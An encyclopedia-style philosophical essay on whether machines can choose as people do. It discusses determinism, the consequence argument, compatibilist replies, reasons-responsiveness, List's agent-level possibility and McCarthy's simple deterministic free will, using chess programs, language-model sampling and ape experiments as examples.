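# Whether machines can choose as humans do

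## What counts as choosing, and how a machine gets from input to output

Whether machines can choose is a question in the philosophy of mind and action. It has become more important in practice as software has taken on decisions that people used to make, such as driving a car, approving a loan or diagnosing an illness. People commonly say that a chess program "chooses" a move or that a route planner "picks" a road. On reflection, many people would withdraw those verbs, usually because the program and its input fixed the output, so the machine could not have done anything else. Christian List (2025) presents this objection, which he goes on to reject, in *Can AI systems have free will?* According to the objection, a deterministic program never reaches a fork in the road, because its state at every moment settles what it does next.

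Sceptics about free will say the same of people. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List illustrates their argument with his morning tea. If the fundamental laws of physics are deterministic, the state of the universe at the Big Bang was enough to bring about the tea, and he could not have had coffee. He names Sam Harris, Jerry Coyne and Yuval Noah Harari among the writers who have told a wide public that free will is an illusion. The argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) has two premises: a person who acts of her own free will could have done otherwise, and if determinism is true, nobody can do otherwise than she actually does. It follows that if determinism is true, nobody acts of her own free will. Neither premise depends on whether the agent is made of neurons or silicon, so a critic who uses the argument against machines has to accept it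 for people too, or find a relevant difference between them.

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of a system or world, together with its laws or program, fixes what happens next. Engineers build ordinary programs to be deterministic. Whether the world is deterministic, and so whether people are, is an open question, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* there is no agreement even on whether anyone could find out. Determinism differs from predictability. If a world like ours were deterministic, no finite being inside it could compute its future, and parts of a world without determinism could still be highly predictable. Even when a language model runs deterministically, in most cases the only way to learn what it will write is to run it. Determinism also differs from fatalism, which holds that certain things will happen whatever anyone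 does, whereas under determinism what people do is part of how things come about.

Compatibilists hold that free choice can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. List cites a survey of professional philosophers in which almost 60% called themselves compatibilists, so the objection to machine choice starts from a premise that most of them reject, at least for people. The dispute interests people largely because it bears on moral responsibility, which means being a proper target of praise or blame for what one has done. Philosophers typically take free choice to be necessary for moral responsibility. List adds that it is not sufficient, because responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. He thinks other animals largely lack this capacity, even those that plausibly have free will, such as the great apes.

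Agency is the capacity to act toward goals based on how one represents the world, but usage varies considerably. In the broadest sense recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, anything that causes a change is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues describe a "minimal agency" that a bacterium has, because it regulates its interactions with its surroundings and maintains its own metabolism, but that no artificial system yet has. When engineers call a system an "AI agent", that therefore doesn't establish whether it has agency in the philosophical sense.

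### Three senses of one word

In its weakest sense, choosing means selecting one output where others were available, by whatever process. Computer scientists often use the word this way. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain that sampling from a language model means choosing the next word according to its probability, and they compare this to rolling a die, which involves no deliberation.

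Deliberate choice means representing alternatives, comparing them and acting on the comparison, as a diner does when she weighs the price of the fish against her appetite for it. Free choice is the kind of choice that people usually think necessary for holding the chooser responsible. In List's example, a judge attributes a premeditated crime to the offender's free will, but not harm that a sleepwalker causes. A choice can be deliberate without being free. A man with a compulsion to steal may compare shops in great detail, and a court may still doubt that he stole freely.

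Disputes about whether machines can choose often depend on which sense of "choosing" the parties have in mind. List gives the example of a 2022 paper in which Blum and Blum define free will as the ability to violate physics, and its exercise as choosing between two or more options. Neither people nor machines have free will by the first definition, but any animal or machine with a suitable architecture can exercise it by the second, even though nothing about the machine has changed. In several of the disputes in later sections, one party demonstrates selection or comparison, the other denies free choice, and both can be right.

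### From thermostat to AI agent

A thermostat measures the room temperature and switches the heating on if it is below a set value. This is a situation-action rule, which maps a situation directly to an action without comparing alternatives. The thermostat selects, in the weak sense, between on and off, and it would have left the heating off had the room been warmer. Acting differently when the situation differs is therefore not enough to establish deliberate choice. This makes a common defence of machine choice incomplete, since it relies on the fact that machines, like people, act differently in different situations.

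A classic chess program uses look-ahead, which means working out the consequences of possible actions before taking one. Suppose it has two legal moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program generates the four resulting positions and gives each a score, positive if its own side stands better. After A the scores are +3 and −5, and after B they are +1 and 0. The program values each move by its lower score, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. A is therefore worth −5 and B is worth 0, so the program plays B, even though A could have led to the highest-scoring position. Real programs search many moves deep and skip most of the possible lines, but the principle is the same. If a scored position that is not on the board counts as a represented alternative, this process fits the definition of deliberate choice almost exactly,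 which is why philosophers often use the chess program as a test case. A simple version of the program is also fully deterministic, so a deterministic system can compare alternatives.

A language model is a neural network that developers have trained to predict text. It works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and τ is the temperature, the setting that governs how much chance enters the selection, the probability of that token is

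*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ).

The network's part in the step ends there, with a set of probabilities. Separate code picks the token.

In an invented example, the text so far is "To get to Leeds on Friday, take the", and at temperature one the model gives "train" a probability of 0.6, "bus" 0.3 and "car" 0.1. (A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, nearly all of them with tiny probabilities.) At temperature zero the formula would require dividing by zero, so software simply takes the most probable token, which here is "train" every time. This agrees with the formula's behaviour as τ shrinks, because the top token's probability approaches 1. Jurafsky and Martin call this greedy decoding and note that it always yields the same string when the context and model are identical. For temperatures between zero and one, one can raise each of the three probabilities to the power 1/τ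 and rescale. At 0.5, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum gives the second column below.

| Next token | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train | 1 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| bus | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| car | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

At temperature one, the code needs a random number. For example, it might draw a number between 0 and 1 and output "train" if the number is below 0.6, "bus" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "car" if it is above 0.9. The number normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, a formula that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. If seed 41 gives 0.72 as its first number, the output is "bus", and it will be "bus" every time the step is run with that seed. Seed 42 might give 0.35, which produces "train". With a fixed seed, the model is therefore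 as deterministic at temperature one as at temperature zero. Chat services usually start from a fresh seed that the user never sees, so from the outside it looks as if the system could have produced a different output.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, describes a digital computer with a "random element", an instruction to throw a die or do the electronic equivalent. He reports that some people credited such a machine with free will, though he would not use the phrase himself. He also points out that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a program that uses the digits of pi has a similar effect. That seems right, and it is a reason not to treat variety in a machine's output as evidence of anything beyond selection.

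Each new token then joins the text, and the network computes new probabilities from the longer text. After "take the bus", likely continuations mention bus stations rather than train platforms, so a single draw can change the rest of the answer. The procedure doesn't require the model to work out where "bus" would lead before selecting it. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, even if another token would have led to a better answer. Networks might still learn to plan ahead, but researchers have to look inside them to find out, because the sampling procedure doesn't show whether they do.

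An AI agent is a language model equipped with tools and memory to carry out tasks over many steps. The extra parts are mostly ordinary software. A controlling program gives the model the user's goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model then generates text. If the text contains a request in an agreed format, such as a search for trains to Leeds on Friday, the program runs the search, adds the results to the record and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or a limit stops it.

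Suppose the search finds no seats. The probability of "train" might fall from 0.6 to 0.02, and the agent goes on to look for a bus. The network's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Only the context and the activity it produces in the network change, as Jurafsky and Martin explain for prompting in general. Many agents also write out several options and compare them before they act. This reads as deliberate choice, but we can't tell from the text alone whether the written comparison produces the action or only accompanies it.

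### Input, internal state and the same situation again

Input is what a person or machine receives from outside before acting. Internal state is everything inside the system that affects its output, such as memory, weights, random seed or brain activity. In a toy machine described by Turing, a wheel with three positions clicks round once a second unless a lever holds it still, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. The lever is the input and the wheel's position is the internal state. Someone who watched only the lever would see the lamp sometimes lit and sometimes dark at the same setting, and might suspect chance or whim. Someone who could also see the wheel could predict every flash.

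A language model's input is the prompt, while its weights, temperature and seed are part of its internal state. For an AI agent, the division between input and internal state depends on whether the system in question is the model or the whole agent. The record of earlier steps is input to the model because it comes from outside the model, but it is part of the whole agent's internal state because it serves as the agent's memory. Claims that an AI system "did something different with the same input" therefore need checking, since the record may have changed even though the user's request did not.

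A program's full state is finite, and an engineer can copy it. The Manchester computer that Turing describes could store about 165,000 binary digits, or roughly twenty kilobytes. A modern language model's state is far larger but still finite. It consists of the weights, the text so far, the settings, the current place in the random sequence, and the software and hardware that do the arithmetic. An engineer can save this state, run the program, then restore the state and run it again, either unchanged or with only one item changed. Experimenters have measured differences between supposedly identical runs, but these usually occur because some part of the state was not copied.

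No one can record the complete state of a person's brain, let alone restore it, and a person who hears the same question twice remembers the first time. Restoring a brain could also require extreme precision. Turing remarks that in the universe as a whole, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later, but that digital machines do not magnify small errors in this way. If brains are anywhere near that sensitive, even a very good copy would soon diverge from the original.

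Only a machine can be put in exactly the same situation twice, including its internal state. Experimenters who study people have to use a similar situation, on another day or with another person, so they should expect some difference in the answers whether or not determinism is true. A critic who says that a machine always does the same thing in the same situation, and that a person does not, is counting the internal state as part of the situation for the machine but not for the person.

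## Arguments about whether a determined system could have done otherwise

### The consequence argument

If an engineer restores a program's full state and runs it again, the output is the same. Whether the program could have produced a different output is a further question, and philosophers have long argued over the same question about people. The best-known argument that a determined agent could not have done otherwise is Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* gives an informal version: if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor those events are up to us, so our acts are not up to us either.

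Van Inwagen's 1975 version, which Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982), concerns a judge who can stop an execution by raising his hand at a certain time. Nobody has threatened or drugged him. He deliberates calmly and keeps his hand down, and the criminal dies. Let P₀ be a complete description of the physical world at some moment before the judge's birth, L all the laws of physics joined into one proposition, and P a complete description of the world at the moment he keeps his hand down. An agent can "render a proposition false" if he has the power to produce conditions that would be enough to make it false. The premises are as follows.

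1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. If the judge had raised his hand, P would have been false.
3. If premise 2 is true and he could have raised his hand, he could have rendered P false.
4. If he could have rendered P false, and P₀ and L together entail P, he could have rendered the conjunction of P₀ and L false.
5. If he could have rendered that conjunction false, he could have rendered L false.
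6. He could not have rendered L false.

It follows that if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. Premise 4 relies on the logical point that whatever would make P false would also make false anything that entails P. For premise 5, van Inwagen joins a true claim about the defeat of the Spanish Armada in 1588 to the claim that he never visits Alaska. He can make the conjunction false only by going to Alaska, because he can't change what happened to the Armada. The judge can't change P₀ either, and so could make the conjunction of P₀ and L false only by making L false. To support premise 6, van Inwagen imagines a physicist who could build an accelerator that sends protons at twice the speed of light, but who never builds it. Even if nothing ever travels faster than light, that is not a law if the physicist could make something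 do so.

The same argument applies to the chess program that compared moves A and B and played B. P₀ becomes the program's saved state before the game, plus everything its opponent does during the game, since a program receives input from outside and the universe as a whole does not. L becomes the program's code and how the hardware executes it. Together these entail move B, and the program had no more control over them than the judge had over the laws and the remote past. Code is not a law of nature, and some programs rewrite their own, but a deterministic program's earlier code and state determine how it does so, and the argument then applies to the earlier code.

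The argument therefore has the same form for the program and the judge. An ordinary program is deterministic by design, so the conclusion holds outright for it, whereas for the judge it depends on whether determinism is true. This difference does little to help a critic of machines, because an engineer could make the program indeterministic by connecting it to a Geiger counter, and few people would say that the counter had given it free choice.

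In 1983 van Inwagen published a shorter version that uses an operator N. "N*p*" means that *p* is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. This version relies on two rules. Under rule Alpha, if *p* is logically necessary (written □*p*), then N*p*. Under rule Beta, N*p* and N(*p* ⊃ *q*) together imply N*q*, where "⊃" means "if … then". Q stands for any true statement about what someone does.

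| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| □((P₀ & L) ⊃ Q) | determinism |
| □(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ Q)) | logic |
| N(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ Q)) | Alpha |
| N P₀ | no one has a choice about the remote past |
| N(L ⊃ Q) | Beta |
| N L | no one has a choice about the laws |
| N Q | Beta |

Most of the dispute over the logic concerns Beta, to which McKay and Johnson found a counterexample. Suppose nobody tossed a fair coin. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody could have ensured that a toss would come up heads, and the same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta then imply that nobody had a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But anyone nearby did have that choice, since they could have tossed it. Van Inwagen revised the argument in response, and few compatibilists now base their case on this flaw.

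They more often reject one of the two premises about what is beyond our control. According to *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025), some hold that the judge was free to raise his hand even though the past would have been different if he had, while others hold that the laws of nature would have been different. Neither group thinks that he could have changed the past or broken a law of nature. Both positions are counterintuitive, because most people think that the past limits what they can do now. The corresponding claims about the chess program are that it could have played A, but that either its stored state or its code would then have been different. These may sound worse than the claims about the judge, but perhaps only because an engineer could point to the number or line of code that would have differed.

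### What an agent would have done if it had chosen to

An older compatibilist reply is the conditional analysis of "could", which holds that S could have done A if and only if S would have done A had S chosen to. By this test, the judge could have raised his arm, because nothing was holding it and it would have gone up if he had chosen to raise it. This is consistent with determinism, since a different choice would have been a different cause. If the analysis is correct, van Inwagen's argument must contain a false premise. But he thinks his premises are so evident that any analysis of "can" that conflicts with them must be wrong.

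Keith Lehrer's 1968 objection, also in Watson's anthology, doesn't depend on the consequence argument. Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of candy that contains small red sugar balls. In the example, he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and cannot bring himself to choose one. The conditional "if he had chosen to take one, he would have" is true, since nothing is wrong with his hand, but he could not have taken one.

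Bruce Aune had replied to an earlier form of this argument that it begs the question. If "he could" means "he would if he chose", nobody who accepts that definition will agree that the conditional can be true of a man who lacks the ability. Lehrer answered that he needed only a logically possible case, and that a person could, logically, lose any of his powers by failing to choose something. He imagined a device in his brain that paralyses him when he doesn't choose a certain act. The candy is the better example because phobias are real, and people who have never heard of the conditional analysis would say that a person with this phobia couldn't take one. A defender of the analysis might add that S must also have been able to choose A. But "able" then needs its own analysis, and "would have chosen A if S had chosen to choose A" raises the same question about whether S could have chosen to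 choose A.

It is easy to build a machine version. In the chess example, the program played B because its worst outcome was 0, while A's was −5. Now take a second copy of the program, and suppose that a programmer has deleted A from the list of moves that it compares. It also plays B. The routine that carries out moves is intact, so if the comparison had passed on A, the program would have played A. The conditional analysis therefore implies that the second program could have played A, just as the first could. That seems wrong, because A was never on its list. (Developers can do much the same to a language model, by blocking a token so that its probability is always zero.)

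The two programs are deterministic and behave identically in this position, so to tell them apart we have to change it. Suppose one of the opponent's pieces stands elsewhere, so that the reply worth −5 is no longer legal. A is now worth +3, and the intact program plays it, while the altered one still plays B. According to the consequence argument, neither program could have played A in the original position. That may be true in some sense, but it leaves out a difference that anyone repairing the programs would need to know about. Watson makes a similar point about people. He says we can tell an ordinary thief from a kleptomaniac without supposing that the thief's acts are undetermined, because the kleptomaniac's capacity for practical deliberation is impaired.

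### Austin's putt and the two chess programs

J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, described missing a very short putt and being annoyed because he could have holed it. He meant that he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were", not that he would have holed it in different conditions or if he had tried, since he did try. But he added that further experiments might confirm his belief.

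Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, think the example of Austin's missed putt has misled people. They analyse "could have" using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. "Austin could have holed the putt" is true if he holes it in at least one world in a set X, and the difficulty is deciding which worlds belong in X. If X is very wide, it includes worlds in which an incompetent Austin has taken years of lessons and become a champion, so the sentence is true of almost anyone. If X contains only worlds that exactly match ours up to the moment of the putt, then under determinism he misses in all of them. Taylor and Dennett say X should contain worlds very similar to ours, and that there is no good reason to limit it to exact matches.

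*Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010), a summary of the paper on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains that Austin's own remark about further experiments supports them. If Austin goes back to the green and holes nine putts out of ten, he makes each putt in slightly different conditions. These putts are evidence about the one he missed only if his ability covers a range of similar situations.

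Taylor and Dennett's main illustration is a computer on which two chess programs play each other repeatedly. The games vary because the programs use pseudo-random numbers at some points. But restarting the computer resets the seed, and Taylor and Dennett point out that running the same program again will then produce exactly the same varied series of games (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*).

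Suppose, to add some invented details, that one of the programs loses the twelfth game after missing a knight sacrifice that would have won it. If we replay the game from the same seed, it misses the sacrifice every time, but this shows only that the program is deterministic. A better test of whether it could have played the sacrifice is to set up 200 similar positions, each with a pawn moved, and run them with different seeds. If the program finds the winning sacrifice in 140 of them, then it could have played it in game twelve in the sense that Austin could have holed the putt he missed. If it finds none, perhaps because it searches only three moves ahead and the sacrifice pays off on the sixth, then it couldn't have played it. The other program might search six moves ahead and find the sacrifice in nearly all the positions, so the two programs can differ in what they are able to do even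 though both are deterministic.

On this account, the same test of ability applies to machines and people. A golfer shows what he can do over many putts, and a program over many positions and random seeds. Only a program can be rerun from exactly the same situation, but if Taylor and Dennett are right, getting the same result every time would be no evidence that it could not have done otherwise.

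Incompatibilists reply that Taylor and Dennett have changed the question. The original question was whether Austin could have holed that particular putt, given everything that was true at the time; nobody doubts that he can hole short putts in general. A reader of Philosophical Disquisitions compares Taylor and Dennett's approach to saying that the golfer could have made the shot if the grass had been at a different angle. Another reader, who is not an incompatibilist, says incompatibilists will regard the other possible worlds as imaginary, so it seems unfair to blame someone for not having acted as he does in them.

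This answer is correct about the general ability that Taylor and Dennett describe, but the incompatibilist is asking about a single occasion. Still, it's not clear that a yes to the incompatibilist's question would be worth having. The blogger asks what could make the difference between holing and missing if everything about the golfer, including his character and state of mind, were exactly the same. The difference could not be anything about him, so it is hard to see how it could make him more responsible. The Geiger counter raises the same problem. Information Philosopher objects that a chess computer with a source of real quantum randomness would not repeat its games after a restart. That is true, but the randomness would not make the program any better at finding the sacrifice.

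### Reasons-responsiveness

Similar situations differ from the actual one in many ways, and only some of those differences ought to affect what an agent does. In *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the most detailed account of which differences matter. They ask whether the process that led to an act was responsive to reasons. *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will* (Kokko, 2023) defines reasons-responsiveness as the ability to act on the reasons one has. Fischer and Ravizza divide it into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises.

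A woman drives to work by the motorway. If the radio had announced that the motorway was closed, would she have seen this as a reason to take another road, and would she have taken it? If she would have heard the announcement without grasping that it affected her, she lacks receptivity. An addict may instead see clearly why he should not take the drug but take it anyway, in which case his reactivity is poor.

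Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. The reasons an agent would recognise must form a pattern that other people can understand, and must include some moral reasons. For example, someone who would refuse a concert ticket because it cost £1,000, but would see no objection to paying £2,000 for it, does not show such a pattern. Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the same process would lead the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza argue that a process that can react to one such reason can react to any. Alfred Mele objected with the case of an agoraphobic man who will not go next door for his daughter's wedding, but who would leave the house if it were on fire. He satisfies the reactivity condition, yet it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. Requiring him to react to a reasonable range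 of reasons would avoid this result, but anyone who proposed this would have to say how wide the range must be.

Fischer and Ravizza's account doesn't require that an agent could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an act even if he could not have avoided it. In cases of this kind, a hidden neurosurgeon would intervene if the person were about to choose something the surgeon didn't want, but the person chooses as the surgeon wants and the surgeon does nothing. In a machine version, a supervising program would overwrite any move other than B, but the chess program arrives at B by its usual comparison of moves. Fischer and Ravizza would assess that comparison and ignore the unused supervisor. They can therefore accept the consequence argument and still hold that determined agents are responsible for what they do.

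Responsiveness depends on what a system would do if its input were different, so experimenters can test it in both people and machines. The chess program is highly responsive, but only to reasons for and against chess moves. If a message arrived saying that its opponent had collapsed, it would go on calculating. It fails the account's test because it recognises no moral reasons, not because it is deterministic. A language model can at least process the message, but experiments would have to show whether it responds to such reasons in a stable pattern.

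Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process be the agent's own. In their view, a person makes it her own by coming to see herself as the source of her acts and as a fair target for other people's praise and resentment. They added this condition partly to exclude people whose responsiveness somebody else has implanted. A critic could argue that developers have implanted all of a machine's responsiveness. In principle, the condition is the same for people and machines, but it's much less clear what would count as a machine meeting it.

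### List's agent-level possibility

List thinks that an agent can have alternative possibilities even in a deterministic world. An example with four microstates (complete physical descriptions of a system), *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, shows how. The laws take *a* to *c* and *b* to *d*, so the physical level is deterministic. Suppose that *a* and *b* are possible states of List's brain before his morning drink, and that he takes tea in *c* and coffee in *d*. The difference between *a* and *b* is tiny, perhaps the timing of a few neurons, and does not affect what he believes, wants or is thinking about. Psychologically, *a* and *b* are therefore the same state, M, which either tea or coffee can follow. Only one drink is possible given his full physical state, but both are possible given his psychological state.

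According to List, the sense of "possible" relevant to free choice is psychological, because it is agents who choose and physics does not describe agents. He accepts that psychological facts depend on physical ones, so there can be no psychological difference without a physical difference. But many physical states can realise the same psychological state, which allows the psychological level to be indeterministic even when the physical level is deterministic.

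The language model in the train example fits this pattern. Let *a* be the model with seed 41, which leads to "bus", and *b* the same model with seed 42, which leads to "train". The prompt, weights and probabilities are identical. If the seed isn't part of what the model represents about the journey, *a* and *b* are the same at the level of representations, and both answers are open at that level. At temperature zero the seed has no effect, so this kind of openness disappears. It would return if we described the input more coarsely, such as "a question about getting to Leeds", because differently worded questions can lead to different answers. How many options a system has depends on how coarsely we describe it, so List needs a principled way to choose the level. He proposes using whichever level best explains the system's behaviour.

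Kokko objects that this kind of openness is mere randomness. Suppose M includes everything that matters psychologically, including all of List's reasons, and those reasons clearly favour tea. If M still leaves coffee open, he might take coffee despite having every reason not to, which would make him less responsive to reasons without making him freer. List and Wlodek Rabinowicz have replied that an agent need not endorse every option open to him. List could take the coffee, but he endorses only the tea, and an act is free only if the agent endorses it and could have done something else. Kokko doesn't think this is enough, because if the whole process is indeterministic, nothing ensures that the agent will do what he endorses.

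Kokko proposes that the step from reasons to choice may be deterministic, and that the openness belongs elsewhere at the psychological level. A simple chess program has something like this structure, since the rules give it several legal moves and its comparison of them determines which one it plays. His objection has more force against a language model at temperature one, where the model gives "train" twice the probability of "bus" and the seed still produces "bus" about three times in ten. Some people deny that machines choose because they consider them too deterministic, but if Kokko is right, the problem in this case is randomness, which weakens the connection between the model's assessment of the options and its output.

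A different objection is that agent-level possibility reflects only our ignorance. Either *a* or *b* would have realised M, but List's brain was in state *a* that morning, and *a* leads to tea. *No Easy Compatibilism* compares this to a video game in which the player believes that two outcomes are still available. Either of two states of the code could have produced the picture on the screen, but the code is in only one of them, and that state leads to only one outcome. A player who discovered this would conclude that she had never had a real alternative. Kokko raises the same objection, which threatens List's account even if his reply about randomness succeeds.

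List would say that the objection confuses two levels because it includes facts about physics in a claim about what agents have a choice about. That reply is not convincing because, as *No Easy Compatibilism* points out, it makes sense to say that someone has a choice about whether there is an electron in a particle collider if she can put one there by pressing a button.

But the charge of ignorance isn't quite right either, because M could still lead to either drink even if a scientist had a full printout of List's brain. The printout would show that he was not in the alternative state, *b*. For List to have taken coffee, the physical past or the laws would have had to be different. Traditional compatibilists already say this, and it is close to Taylor and Dennett's claim about similar situations. List gives a reason for choosing one particular set of similar situations, those in which the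 agent's psychology is the same. This will probably not persuade someone who was already unwilling to look beyond the actual situation.

If ignorance cannot create real alternatives for the language model, it cannot create them for a person either. The objection seems stronger against the model because anyone with access to the system can read the seed and see that the answer was going to be "bus", which nobody can do with a brain. But not knowing whether List's brain was in *a* or *b* does not make the coffee any more available to him.

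## The view that choosing is comparing the consequences of alternatives

The arguments so far mostly concern whether more than one course of action was open to an agent. Several computer scientists have started instead from what a system does when it chooses. In their view, it works out what each available action would lead to and takes the one whose result it prefers. A deterministic program can make this kind of deliberate choice, but whether the choice is also free is harder to settle.

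### A two-part mechanism

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gives the most exact version of this view in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002). He divides the mechanism behind an action into two parts. One computes the possible actions and their results. The other decides which result the system prefers and carries out the action that leads to it. A person, animal or machine with both parts has what he calls simple deterministic free will. A thermostat lacks it, because it goes straight from a temperature to an action.

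He writes the theory in situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. Result(*a*, *s*) is the situation that would follow if the actor did *a* in situation *s*, and Prefers(actor, *s*₁, *s*₂) means that the actor prefers *s*₁ to *s*₂. With two actions available, the rule is:

Choose(actor, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if Prefers(actor, Result(*a*₁, *s*), Result(*a*₂, *s*)), and otherwise *a*₂.

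A companion formula adds that the actor does whatever Choose returns.

His example is "greedy John", who always prefers the situation in which he has more money. In situation S₀, John can do A₁ or A₂. A₁ leads to S₁, where he has $2 million, and A₂ leads to S₂, where he has $1 million. To find Choose(John, A₁, A₂, S₀), we compare his wealth in S₁ and S₂. He is richer in S₁, so Prefers(John, S₁, S₂) is true, Choose returns A₁, and John does A₁. If the sums were swapped, the rule would return A₂. If they were equal, it would also return A₂, but only because A₂ comes second in the formula. In a 1988 message to an AI mailing list, Kort had proposed a similar system with a third part that tosses a coin to settle ties.

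Result alone is a nondeterministic theory. It gives one outcome for A₁ and another for A₂ but doesn't determine which action John takes. Adding Choose makes the whole theory deterministic, so the system uses a description with several branches to select a single action. The branches are rough descriptions, such as John's bank balance, rather than complete states of the world. McCarthy thinks that part of the problem of building human-level AI is working out what these descriptions should contain.

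The conditional analysis of "could" did not distinguish the intact chess program from the copy whose list lacked move A. McCarthy's mechanism does, because only the intact program worked out the result of A, and so only it chose B over A.

McCarthy leaves out much of what people usually mean by free will. The system need not know that it has choices or be able to report them, and he sets aside praise and blame because they require more structure. He says that anyone who objects on philosophical grounds to calling this real free will can call it imitation free will.

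### Identical moves, different structure

The usual program for tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) looks ahead. Suppose it is playing X and has two Xs in the top row, with the right-hand corner empty. It tries each empty square in turn, finds that the corner wins, and plays there. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, many of which could never arise in play. A programmer could therefore run the look-ahead program on every position in advance and store its moves in a table. A second program would then only have to find the current position in the table and play the stored move.

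No opponent could tell the two programs apart. According to McCarthy, though, the one that looks ahead has simple deterministic free will and the one with the table does not, so whether a system has it depends on its structure as well as its behaviour. This conflicts with the reasons-responsiveness account, because the table gives the same reply as the search however we change the position, and so the two programs respond equally well to reasons for and against each move.

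Ken Thompson built tables of this sort for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. A program could look ahead in the middle of the game and switch to Thompson's tables at the end. By McCarthy's criterion, it would stop choosing when its play became flawless. That sounds odd, but the moves were compared earlier, when Thompson's computer worked backwards from finished games to fill in the tables.

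McCarthy considered it infeasible to look up moves in a table for chess positions with more than five pieces, and conjectured that any successful program for the full game must look ahead. If he was right, good play at full chess would be evidence that a program compares the consequences of its moves. This is harder to judge for a neural network that has learned to go from a position to a move, because it doesn't store every position and no one wrote a search into it. Only measurements inside the network can show whether it represents future moves.

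### The ape and the six baffles

Nobody can read an ape's program, so McCarthy proposed an experiment that would use behaviour as evidence of the program's structure. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off one side of a shelf or the other. The prize hits a baffle, a plate that deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. The experimenter sets the baffle before each trial, and the ape can see the whole apparatus. With one baffle, however, the ape could learn which way to move the lever for each setting without thinking about where the prize would go.

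He therefore suggested a sequence of about six baffles. With two settings each, six baffles give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The experimenter trains the ape on 32 of these and tests it on the other 32. An ape that had only memorised the right push for each trained combination would have to guess in the test, with about one chance in 286 of getting 24 or more right. If the ape succeeds on the new combinations without further trial and error, McCarthy thinks it reasonable to conclude that it can predict the effects of the successive bounces.

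Success would show that the ape had not just memorised a table, but it could still have used a shortcut. If each baffle in its second setting sends the prize to the opposite side, the answer depends only on whether the number of baffles in that setting is odd or even. If the last baffle always settles where the prize lands, the ape needs to look only at that one. An ape that had learned either rule in the training trials would pass. Even an ape that did follow the bounces might do so for only one position of the lever, and push the other way whenever the prize would go to its rival. It would have predicted one consequence, but McCarthy's definition requires the results of both actions. Failure would show even less, because an animal that can compare simpler outcomes might be unable to follow six bounces.

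Experiments with real apes have run into the same difficulty. In *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes* (2012), apes had to use tools to reach food at different distances. They could have succeeded every time by taking the longest tool, without relating its length to the distance. In some trials their choices didn't fit that rule, but did fit the slightly more complicated rule of trying the longest tool within reach and fetching the next if it failed. *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) found that chimpanzees and orangutans could keep an object and trade it for food after a considerable delay. But they had been trained extensively, and may have picked the object out of habit, without thinking of the trade.

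McCarthy believed that almost no animals compare consequences, though he had heard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett of experiments suggesting that apes sometimes do. The best evidence against his view is in Mulcahy's *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* (2018), a study of an orangutan that hung up the tool he was using to rake in rewards. The orangutan did this mostly when he could anticipate needing the tool again, and rarely when he could not. The study covers only one animal, and foreseeing a need is not quite the same as weighing two actions, but a fixed habit of hanging up the tool would not have produced this difference.

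McCarthy described a more direct test for frogs. He assumed that a frog reacts to a fly without considering what catching it would be like. Suppose that an area of the frog's brain responds differently to the taste of different kinds of fly, and shows a weaker version of the same response when the frog only sees one. If a frog that saw two kinds of fly showed the two responses one after the other, and then consistently struck at the same kind, McCarthy would give up his assumption. Nobody had done this experiment, but it fits his criterion better than the baffles do because it tests for the comparison itself.

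### A determined sum is still a sum

Gary Drescher, whose notion of a choice system McCarthy thought close to his own, uses the term "choice machines" for machines, including people, that make choices. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he imagines a virtual world that runs as a deterministic program. An agent in it stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and fall if it moved left. It wants the fruit and wants to avoid the fall, so it moves right. The program determined this move from the start, but the agent's reasoning about the cliff is part of what produced it. An agent that moved at random would sometimes fall, and one that decided there was no point in doing anything would get no fruit.

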